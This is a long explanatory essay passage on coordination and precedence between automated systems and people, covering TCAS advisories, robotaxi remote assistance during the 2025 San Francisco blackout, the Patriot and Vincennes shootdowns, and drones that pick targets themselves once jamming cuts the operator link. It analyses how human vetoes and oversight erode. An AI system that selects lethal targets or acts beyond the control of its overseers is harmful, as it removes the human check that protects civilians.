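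Some refusals are nevertheless sound. If two crews are keeping apart by eye as they approach parallel runways and TCAS advises one of them to climb, that crew may well be right to continue, since abandoning the approach would also disturb the traffic behind it. But the other crew may not know that the advisory has been refused, and the refusal can become dangerous if an aircraft later turns or the crew has identified the wrong one. A refusal is easiest to justify when the crew can keep the right aircraft in view and each crew already knows what path to expect from the other. Compliance statistics therefore exaggerate the problem if they count every refusal as an error. A safety case that assumes perfect compliance still understates it, because some refusals are dangerous.

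### Designing for a contradiction

The designer should decide in advance which instruction takes priority and write the rule the same way for everyone. At Überlingen, each document made some sense on its own, but the crew could have used them together to justify either choice. A usable rule also applies regardless of which instruction came first and lists the exceptions. Crews and controllers then have to practise handling the conflict, because they have only a few seconds to recall the rule while hearing opposite orders.

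A machine that advises a person also has to check what the person does. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's computer predicted a climb even though it measured a descent. The machine must allow enough time for a normal response before it treats the advice as refused, and it has to coordinate any new advice with the other machine. Designers should test it with people who respond late, start correctly and then stop, or change direction twice, as well as with people who disobey.

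Anyone else who can give orders also needs to know what the machine has advised. In 2002, the controller could learn of an advisory only if a crew reported it by radio. The BFU recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically. The TCAS design already included the radio link for this, and the Boston researchers used it to collect their data.

Such a display might have stopped the controller's second order, though not his first, which he began before any advisory existed. If his radar picture updated every 12 seconds, as the times in the report suggest, one update came 4 seconds after the advisories and 3 seconds before he repeated the order. A system that received and displayed the advisories without delay could have shown him then that TCAS was directing the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. He would have had very little time to notice, but the next update,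 20 seconds before the collision, would have given him another chance to withdraw the order.

An automatic display also makes it less clear who is responsible. Under the 2002 procedures, a controller stopped being responsible for separating an aircraft once it departed from its clearance to follow an advisory. A display shows what TCAS has advised, but not whether the crew will obey. If the controller stops separating the aircraft as soon as an advisory appears and the crew ignores it, nobody may be managing the conflict. If the controller keeps giving instructions until the crew complies, those instructions may contradict an advisory the crew is about to follow. The controller should probably stop telling either aircraft to climb or descend as soon as the advisory appears, but keep telling each crew where the other aircraft is.

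## Self-driving vehicles and the staff who assist them

Unlike an airliner in flight, a driverless car can usually stop and wait for a person when its software cannot determine what to do. Companies that run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, rely on this. When the software is uncertain, it sends a question to a remote assistance employee, who may be on another continent and usually has much more time to answer than a pilot does. But a few dozen employees may serve thousands of cars, and a single event can stop hundreds at once.

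### Coordination by message

Cars could also settle some conflicts among themselves by radio, as airliners do. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), a standard from the car-industry engineering body SAE International, describes vehicles that share their state (such as position), share their intent (such as a planned path) or seek agreement on a plan (such as a merge). Connected Automated Driving's *CDA cooperation classes*, a European reference page based on an earlier edition of the standard, also lists prescriptive cooperation, in which a vehicle follows orders.

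Sharing state only improves the receiver's picture of its surroundings. For example, Connected Automated Driving's *Status-sharing cooperation* describes equipment at a crossing that alerts nearby cars to an approaching pedestrian. A car can combine this alert with data from its own sensors. Under prescriptive cooperation, by contrast, the vehicle carries out the instructions it receives, but only in circumstances where its makers designed it to do so.

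Suppose car A is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second, 300 metres before the point where a slip road joins. Car B is on the slip road, travelling at 25 metres per second, 250 metres before the same point. If neither changes speed, both will reach that point in 10 seconds.

If the cars share only their positions and speeds, each computer can predict the conflict but not how the other car will respond. If both slow down by the same amount, they will still arrive together. Sharing planned paths makes the prediction more reliable, but it doesn't settle which car gives way.

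B sends a second path along with its planned one. On the second path, B would accelerate at about 0.6 metres per second squared and arrive after 9 seconds, provided that A arrives no earlier than 10.5 seconds. A's software checks that the car can slow down at about 0.3 metres per second squared without disrupting the traffic behind, then changes its planned path. When B receives the new path, it accelerates. The cars pass the junction 1.5 seconds apart, and B joins at about the speed of the motorway traffic. If A went first with the same gap and kept its speed, B would have to join at about 18 metres per second, which is dangerously slow. The exchange therefore helps the cars find the better order as well as avoid a collision.

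If A declines or the message is lost, B has to give way to A as it would to a car without a radio, because the exchange has no tie-break like the one in TCAS. Prescriptive cooperation removes the negotiation. In SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024), roadside equipment directs the merge, and the cars support it by sending messages about their state or requests for agreement.

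No person could approve this merge in time. B needs 9 of the 10 seconds for the manoeuvre, so by the formula used earlier for pilots, a person would have 1 second to respond, minus any delay on the link. *Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM)*, a set of online notes on the European scheme by davidjosearaujo, gives paths covering the next 5 to 10 seconds and a rate of 1 to 10 messages a second. At the slowest rate, a request and its reply could use up 2 seconds. Heavy traffic makes this worse because cars share the radio channel and have to send less often when it is congested.

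Judging by the standards, cars that negotiate merges with each other are probably still rare outside trials in 2026. SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) defines messages for American vehicles, and SAE describes its directed-merge procedure as suitable for proof-of-concept tests in simulation and on test tracks. In Europe, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024) was still labelled a "pre-standardization study". *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers*, an early proposal to involve roadside equipment, reported gains in its first results, but these are weak evidence about busy public roads.

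### Settling conflicts by watching

Messages help only if both parties have compatible equipment. If 10% of cars have it, both cars will have it in only 1% of random encounters between two cars. Most cyclists and pedestrians have none. A driverless car must therefore be able to cope without messages, and its maker gains little from adding a radio until many other vehicles have one.

Most driverless cars watch the road users around them, predict their movements and follow traffic rules. These rules determine who goes first without any communication, as the rules of the air do for converging aircraft, but they do not cover every case. At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive normally goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the left gives way. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so under this rule all of them must wait.

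Human drivers usually end such a standoff with a wave or by edging forward. Two cars with identical software may each edge forward after the same pause, detect the other moving, stop, and start again. Random pauses can break this cycle. Suppose each car waits a random time between 0 and 4 seconds and needs half a second to detect that the other has started. The chance that they start too close together is about 23% on the first attempt, and just over 1% for three attempts in a row. If the cars could exchange identity numbers, they could also compare them, as TCAS does.

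Standoffs between driverless cars are hard to count. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) lists congested merges and waiting behind another stationary vehicle among the ordinary causes of long stops, but does not count them separately. A car waiting for an answer from staff can hold up a line of others, and each of those may send its own request. Answering requests strictly in order of arrival wastes staff time, because answering the car at the front could release the whole line.

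### What remote staff may do

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants permits for driverless cars, defines two jobs in its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A remote assistant can give a car information, advice or a new goal, or alert it that it needs to stop, but does not drive it. A remote driver does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time.

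Employees who only answer a car's requests may still have considerable power over it. A Waymo car facing a dark traffic signal may send staff a request to confirm that it can cross, and wait for the reply. Waymo says the car can also reject what staff suggest, so both have to agree before it moves. If an employee suggests a path instead, the software decides whether to follow it.

Few operators let remote staff drive. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey based on answers from seven companies, found that Tesla's staff can take over from the car at up to 10 mph. Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote driving. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some of Waymo's American staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but had done so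 only in training.

All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this because American accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The doubt seems justified. A car can reject a suggested path into a wall because its sensors detect the wall, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question that its software could not resolve.

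Link delay matters most when a person drives the car remotely. The companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. In 300 milliseconds, a car moves about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 4 metres at 30 mph. Markey's office cites research suggesting that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous.

A slightly longer delay makes little difference to a stationary car. Messages take 250 milliseconds each way for Waymo's overseas staff and 150 for its American staff, so using overseas staff adds 0.2 seconds to an exchange that may take half a minute. The office's concern about knowledge of American traffic rules seems stronger, because the overseas staff need a local driving licence but not an American one. It is unclear whether either issue contributed to the school-bus error.

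### Orders from police and fire crews

Police officers and firefighters may need to move a self-driving car that their department doesn't operate. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes how fire crews do this. They first try hand signals. If those fail, they contact the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release it to the crew, who drive it away. The crew can therefore take control of the car only as the last step and with the company's help.

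New rules are meant to shorten this process. From July 2026, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires makers of light driverless vehicles to certify that staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether the officials telephone or speak through the car. Staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The "or" makes it somewhat unclear whether every company has to offer all three.

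Officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area. A company then has two minutes to send the order to its cars, but this limit doesn't cover the time the cars take to clear the street. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that cars already in the area must leave, and that violations may lead to restrictions on a company's permit. But a car that has stopped because it needs help may be unable to leave.

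The rules for driverless lorries set an order of precedence between people. If an approved route needs a detour and no driver is present, the company's remote staff must follow directions from first responders and traffic controllers. This prevents a disagreement between the police and a remote employee if the employee understands the order and can reach the vehicle.

### When stopping is the default

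A driverless car's default action is usually to stop. The DMV uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Permit applicants must describe how the car will stop safely after a system failure and, as far as practicable, move a safe distance from active lanes. A car waiting in a junction for an answer from staff has stopped, but it may not be in a safe place.

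Whether a car should wait depends on what it is blocking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car at a dark signal has a 99% chance of crossing safely. An unnecessary wait does 1 unit of harm, and an unsafe crossing does 1,000. The expected harm is 0.99 for waiting and 10 for going, so the car should wait. If an ambulance is stuck behind it and an unnecessary wait does 20 units of harm, the expected harm of waiting rises to 19.8. Going is then the better default, even though the car's front sensors detect no difference at the junction.

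The disruption a waiting car causes also depends on how many other cars are waiting. One stationary car may delay a few people, but a hundred may block the streets that an ambulance needs. Software that assesses each car separately will miss most of this disruption.

Cars also usually stop when they lose their connection to staff. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they cannot reach staff in time. California requires a redundant communications network and a plan for when the connection fails. These precautions are sensible, but a power cut can disable traffic signals and mobile networks at the same time, so cars need more help just as staff become harder to reach.

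### How many staff a fleet needs

The average number of employees busy with requests is

staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

With 1,000 cars, one request per car every two hours and 30 seconds per request, about 4 employees are busy. At ten requests per car per hour, 83 are busy. The time each request takes matters just as much as the number of requests:

| Requests per car per hour | Staff busy at 30 seconds per request | Staff busy at 3 minutes per request |
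|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 100 |
| 10 | 83 | 500 |

A company needs spare staff even in normal conditions, because requests come at random. If an average of about 4 requests are in progress, more than 8 will be in progress about 3% of the time. Spare staff can handle this variation, but they help much less when the same event makes every car request assistance.

With too few staff, cars wait longer, but the queue does not grow without limit because a waiting car usually makes no new requests. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for 6 minutes between requests, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. With 70 employees, the fleet gets 140 answers a minute, so each car gets one about every 7.1 minutes and stands still for just over 1 minute of that. With 40 employees, each car gets an answer every 12.5 minutes and stands still for 6.5 minutes. The 43% cut in staff makes each stop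 almost six times as long and leaves more than half the fleet stationary at any moment.

The companies have published little that would let outsiders check such estimates. All seven refused to tell Markey's office how often staff assist their cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) does report that in February 2026, about 70 employees were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one employee for about 43 cars. If each car made one 30-second request every two hours, an average of 12 or 13 employees would be busy at a time.

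### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The company's filing and the city's records give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark; Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours |
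| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | A dispatcher sends out an ambulance, which a stationary Waymo car then blocks |
| 5:28 pm | City staff first call Waymo's emergency line about the ambulance |
| 5:32 pm | The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area of another fire |
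| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher calling about a car that blocks a fire crew there is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The stops totaled at least 53 hours, though Waymo points out that ordinary congestion also caused some of them. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

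The staffing calculation only partly supports Waymo's explanation. If the February staffing figure also applied in December, and the roughly 2,200 cars outside San Francisco each made one 30-second request every two hours, those cars would keep about 9 employees busy and leave 61 for San Francisco. If all 829 cars there were active at once, the 61 employees could answer almost 9 such requests per car per hour. But fewer than 61 may have been available, because the published total includes a specialist team that handles collisions, police and towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

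The number of crossings suggests a lower demand. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the work would have taken 58 staff-hours, enough to keep 29 people busy if it had all fallen within two hours. The 7,000 may leave out cars that got stuck without crossing, and cars can need help for other reasons. Still, brief confirmations alone would probably not have overloaded 70 people.

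Longer requests would explain the backlog more easily. At 3 minutes per request, 829 cars making two requests an hour would keep 83 people busy. Some evidence suggests that the link was also delayed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that poor local connectivity delayed some confirmations. Without the actual number and length of the requests, one cannot tell how much of the delay came from too few staff and how much from bad connections.

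Neither cause fully explains the first incident, because the fire crew found a car in its way at the substation more than two hours before Waymo noticed the surge. A stopped car can obstruct an emergency crew even when remote staff are not overloaded.

The emergency line also failed, although it needed far fewer people. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made 31 calls to it between about 3 and 8 pm, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. An average of only about 0.5 calls were in progress at a time, and most of the call time was spent waiting. A few people reserved for these calls could probably have answered nearly all of them quickly. California's 30-second rule therefore looks achievable, though answering quickly won't get a car moved if staff can't connect to it.

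The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and one public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, up from six the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many more because its staff had other work. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. At least 63 cars needed someone to retrieve them in person, according to SFCTA.

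After Waymo suspended its taxi service, cars already in the area still had to park or return to a depot, and some had to cross more dark junctions on the way. An earlier suspension would probably have helped. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there cross more decisively and request fewer confirmations.

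This change moves some authority from people to software. It makes sense if staff were mostly confirming what the car was about to do anyway, since those requests added delay without improving the decision. If staff were often correcting the software, fewer requests would mean more errors. The published accounts do not include the proportion of requests in which staff disagreed with the car, which would show which is true. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo also declined to tell the city its ratio of staff to cars or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

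### What carries over from aviation

Driverless cars need a fixed precedence rule as much as airliners do, but it can't always put the machine above the person. A car has more recent information than a remote assistant about a cyclist beside it, just as TCAS has more recent information than a controller, so the car's software should be able to refuse to move. But a fire officer knows better than the car which street the engines need. A sensible rule would let officials decide where the car goes but still let its software brake for someone in its path.

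Choosing opposite directions, as TCAS does, is less useful on roads because a car often has no free space on either side. The car avoids a collision by slowing down, which may create a new conflict with the car behind. A junction may also contain a dozen road users, including pedestrians, whose movements radio messages cannot coordinate.

Airliners also differ from robotaxis in that each has its own crew, so the number of people grows with the number of aircraft, and one crew's slow response does not make another crew wait. Robotaxis in a fleet share staff, so a slow response to one car can delay help for others. If every car in Waymo's fleet made two 3-minute requests per hour, one employee could serve only 10 cars, and Waymo would need more than four times its February staff. Reducing the need for requests is much cheaper than adding staff, but it works only if the software can handle those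 situations safely.

A regulator could also limit the number of cars to what the available staff can handle in a foreseeable emergency. California's new rules allow the DMV to restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans based on each fleet's actual performance, and to make the requirements stricter as the fleet grows.

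## Weapons under one command

A robotaxi that cannot work out what to do can usually stop, but an air-defence battery that does nothing lets a missile through, and one that fires too readily may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Battery operators have an advantage over airline crews and controllers because all the launchers belong to one command, which can set the rules for them beforehand.

### Sharing tracks and dividing targets

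Air-defence units build a common picture by exchanging tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position, speed and identity. NATO forces mostly exchange them over Link 16, a radio network built to resist jamming. Several radars may detect the same aircraft, so the units' computers compare positions and speeds, merge the tracks that match and give the result a single track number. Merging errors can show one aircraft as two or two aircraft as one.

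IFF (identification friend or foe) helps identify aircraft by sending a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers in code. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence may mean an enemy, a civil aircraft or a broken transponder.

Two collision avoidance computers have to choose opposite directions, whereas two launchers have to choose different targets. They clash if both fire at one missile and neither fires at the other. Suppose two missiles are approaching, and each launcher has time for one shot, with these invented chances of a hit:

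| | First missile | Second missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Launcher B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If each launcher takes its own best shot, both fire at the first missile and destroy 0.92 missiles on average. If A chooses first and B takes what is left, the average is 1.0. The best plan sends A against the second missile and B against the first, which gives 1.3. A command post that knows all four numbers can find this plan. With several launchers and targets, its software minimises the expected damage

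damage = Σ V × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

V is the value of what a missile threatens, each p is the probability that a launcher assigned to that missile hits it, and the sum covers all the missiles. Even ten launchers and ten missiles allow ten billion assignments, so the software has to use shortcuts.

In the American Patriot system, a battalion command post coordinates several batteries. A battery that loses contact with the post can still use its own radar to defend itself or an assigned area. This is a sensible default against missiles, but the battery no longer receives other units' information about who is flying nearby.

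In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator has to approve a launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless the operator stops it.

### What a veto is worth

Published engagement times range from seconds to minutes. Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun, reportedly takes about 5.5 seconds from detecting a missile flying at twice the speed of sound to destroying it. Cummings (2004) reports in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution.

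The response window depends on how far away the radar can detect the missile. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and a missile is flying at 5 metres. The missile comes over the horizon at about 27.6 km. The ship's interceptors average 900 metres per second and have to hit the missile at least 5 km away. The software needs 4 seconds to form a track and assign a launcher.

An interceptor takes about 5.6 seconds to fly 5 km. A missile at 700 metres per second covers 3.9 km in that time, so the interceptor has to launch before the missile is within 8.9 km. The missile reaches that distance almost 27 seconds after it appears, which leaves the operator 23 seconds. If the crew wants 3 seconds to check whether the first interceptor hit, and time to fire another if it missed, the first has to launch much earlier.

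| Speed of the missile | Time to approve a single shot | Time to approve and keep a second shot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres per second | 66 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 700 metres per second | 23 seconds | 8 seconds |

If each interceptor independently has a 70% chance of hitting, two shots stop 91% of missiles. If the operator takes 15 seconds to approve the first shot at the faster missile, there is no time for a second, and the chance that the missile gets through rises from 9% to 30%.

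A veto causes just as much delay if the computer waits for a possible objection before firing. If the computer fires at once and the interceptor can be ordered to destroy itself, the operator can object during the interceptor's flight, about 15 seconds here, without losing the second shot. This design is better if the self-destruct order works reliably, though it uses up interceptors on false alarms.

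An operator who has ten seconds to veto can read a track's speed, height and IFF status, but can hardly call another unit and wait for an answer. The veto can therefore catch an error that is visible on the operator's own screen, but it offers little protection when the data on that screen is wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The crew had about one minute to decide. It sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

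The software wrongly classified a Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile, because its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was thought to have. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably failed as well. Coordination was poor because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

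Whether the crew trusted the computer too much is harder to judge, because they did check its classification. But the lack of an IFF reply was only weak evidence that the classification was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 friendly aircraft meet the missile criteria by accident for every real anti-radiation missile, and that 2% of those aircraft have a broken IFF. An object that doesn't reply is then still twice as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising general threats and gave them little practice with false alarms, so they had no reason to think this way.

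Within days, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar and damaged it after his warning equipment indicated that a hostile radar was tracking him. The poor identification endangered the batteries too.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Since the loss of the Tornado, batteries had kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that a false ballistic missile track appeared and headquarters ordered the battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery's computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

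The machine error in this case was the false track. The coordination failure was between people who had different ideas of what would follow from "ready". Headquarters apparently expected that somebody would still have to approve a launch once the launchers were ready. But the standby setting had been the human veto, and the order to make the launchers ready removed it, even though the order sounded like a precaution. The operators also trusted the track, but any doubts would have had to come before they obeyed the order, because afterward there was practically no time to stop the launch.

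The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine missiles. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operating style and training that taught operators to trust the software. Designers had reason to favour automation because they had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, so even a very small rate of misclassification was dangerous.

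### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, found that the captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. That is 22 times the ten seconds allowed for a Patriot veto.

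The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, tracking and missile control. An operator reported an identification friend or foe (IFF) code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the Airbus was sending a civil code. The operator had probably left his query aimed at the airport, where a military aircraft was replying. Crew members then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recorded data show it was climbing steadily. The Airbus did not answer the ship's warnings, most of which went out on a military distress frequency that airliners do not monitor.

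Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, so it contributed to the crew's error mainly through the way it displayed that information. The large screens did not show altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, a crew member had to read its altitude from a small display and compare successive values, in a noisy room during a gun battle.

Coordination between ships may have added to the confusion. When the Vincennes and a nearby frigate, the Sides, merged their tracks of the Airbus, its track number changed, and the old number later went to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Someone may have caused the false reports by calling up the old number and reading out the wrong aircraft's height. If so, the computers merged the tracks correctly, but the change of number misled people who used the numbers to talk to each other.

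The crew put too much trust in its first identification, which came from a person's use of the equipment. Fogarty's investigation described how crew members unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. The commander of the Sides watched the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat. His ship was not in the gun battle, which probably made it easier for him to doubt the report.

The captain had the power to approve, and he used it. He waited while the aircraft came closer than 20 nautical miles, the range at which he had planned to fire. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to carefully check the altitude on the display or the civil airline schedule.

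### Dividing work among drones

A commander can divide a group's work before launch by giving each drone its own area or target. This needs no radio link, but if a drone crashes, no other drone takes over its task. A central computer can reassign tasks during the flight if all the drones can communicate with it. Drones can also hold an auction, in which each one broadcasts how long it would take to reach every target, and each target goes to the drone that would reach it soonest. An auction still works when drones are lost, but if jamming cuts communication between two halves of the group, each half may send a drone to the same target.

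Drones that don't divide up their targets duplicate each other's work. If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, on average about 3.5 targets get no drone. Drones that fly and attack together are therefore not necessarily coordinating.

One person can supervise only as many drones as he or she can attend to in turn. Researchers call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = 1 + (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time it then needs from the person)

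One operator can handle 16 drones (a fan-out of 16) if each flies for 5 minutes and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The formula assumes the requests for attention are evenly spaced, and in an attack they are not. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. If all 64 reached that step within a minute, one operator would have less than a second for each.

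*Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes another Ukrainian system as automating 95% of the interception process. The remaining 5% could include the approval, so it is unclear how much the person decides. A Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, covers only about 3 km a minute, so a person usually has time to approve one interception. In a large raid, it is more realistic to approve intercepting a whole group of approaching drones in a stretch of closed airspace.

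### When jamming cuts the link

A drone that loses its operator can fly home, circle, continue to a target the operator has already chosen, or search for a target by itself. The last two look similar, but software chooses the target only in the last. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Russia and Ukraine had until then used machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator had picked. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

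If a drone chooses its own targets whenever it is jammed, the enemy can remove the human from the decision by jamming it. Operators may also see less of these attacks than of any others, so they learn little about the drone's mistakes. The 2012 version of the American directive on autonomous weapons required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle not select new targets if it lost its communications link.

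The earlier comparison of default actions supports that line for most attacks. Jamming prevents an answer whether or not the object below is a legitimate target, so silence isn't evidence that it is. A wrong attack might kill a family in a car, while little is usually lost if a small, cheap drone misses an attack. But when a ship is defending itself against an incoming missile, a failed interception may kill hundreds, so the same comparison often favours firing.

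Some drones operate without a communications link. Ukraine's Hornet drones fly towards a designated area and then identify and track targets autonomously, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). A weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a general area more than 100 miles away.

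### The Ukrainian test disclosed in June 2026

At a Ukrainian embassy press event in June 2026, Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier with no human control over their final choice of targets. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary, gives the most detail. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut in about ten minutes, then switched to full autonomy and searched an assigned area for anything their software recognised.

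The operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and that the testers concluded the attack had destroyed a truck and killed "a couple of soldiers".

Essentially the only source for the claim is Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and wants the rules relaxed. No recording of the attack exists, and on an active front, people found dead and vehicles found destroyed later may have been hit by something else. Small Wars Journal sensibly writes "if true". The account is still plausible, because the technology is not especially difficult and a company has some reason to keep quiet about breaking a taboo.

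Even if the accounts of the test are accurate, they reveal little about how well the drones distinguished soldiers from other people. Nobody watched the drones choose targets, and an inspection afterwards could not show whom they had passed over, or whether a soldier was already wounded or trying to surrender when attacked. The accounts also don't explain what happened to most of the ten drones. Since there were only a handful of casualties, some drones may have missed, attacked the same targets as others, or found nobody in the area.

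Ukraine did not adopt the method widely. Главком attributes this to a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and reports that officials were discussing with companies whether to loosen it. Danylo Polozhukho, a major in a drone regiment that was not involved, said his unit always kept an operator in control. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that choose targets independently. Tom's Hardware describes the ban as covering the targeting of humans, so such tests might be allowed if the targets are vehicles or equipment.

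### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, all civilians. The New York Times reported in August that software had chosen the final target. Its account relies on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators, so almost all the evidence comes from one side in the war.

The evidence is nevertheless fairly detailed. Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator, that the group of about six sent no radio signals, and that investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside. One computer was not encrypted, and the experts said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

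Each piece of evidence supports a different part of the claim. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its target, because the drone could have followed a programmed route. The code is much better evidence, but outsiders must trust the experts' reading of it. Reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the reporters' photographs was its product. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed.

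Accounts disagree about how much of the targeting a human did. Meduza and Rzeczpospolita say operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where the software selected an object, probably propane tanks. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says the operators sent it only to the general area of the station. The first version appears in more and better accounts and is probably closer to the original reporting.

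The difference affects how the weapon is classified and who is to blame. If operators picked the station, people chose to attack a civilian site and the software chose where on that site to strike. The weapon was then arguably semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. If they picked only a neighbourhood, the software chose the station too, and the weapon was autonomous. Headlines call the drone "fully autonomous", but the evidence does not show which of these happened. Bondar herself, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, says the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

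The deaths also seem to have resulted from an ordinary navigation failure. The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона* reports that the drone could not get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching its supposed target. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building and hit the tanks, which could have been worse. Human control makes an attack more deliberate, which protects civilians only if the person in control wants to spare them.

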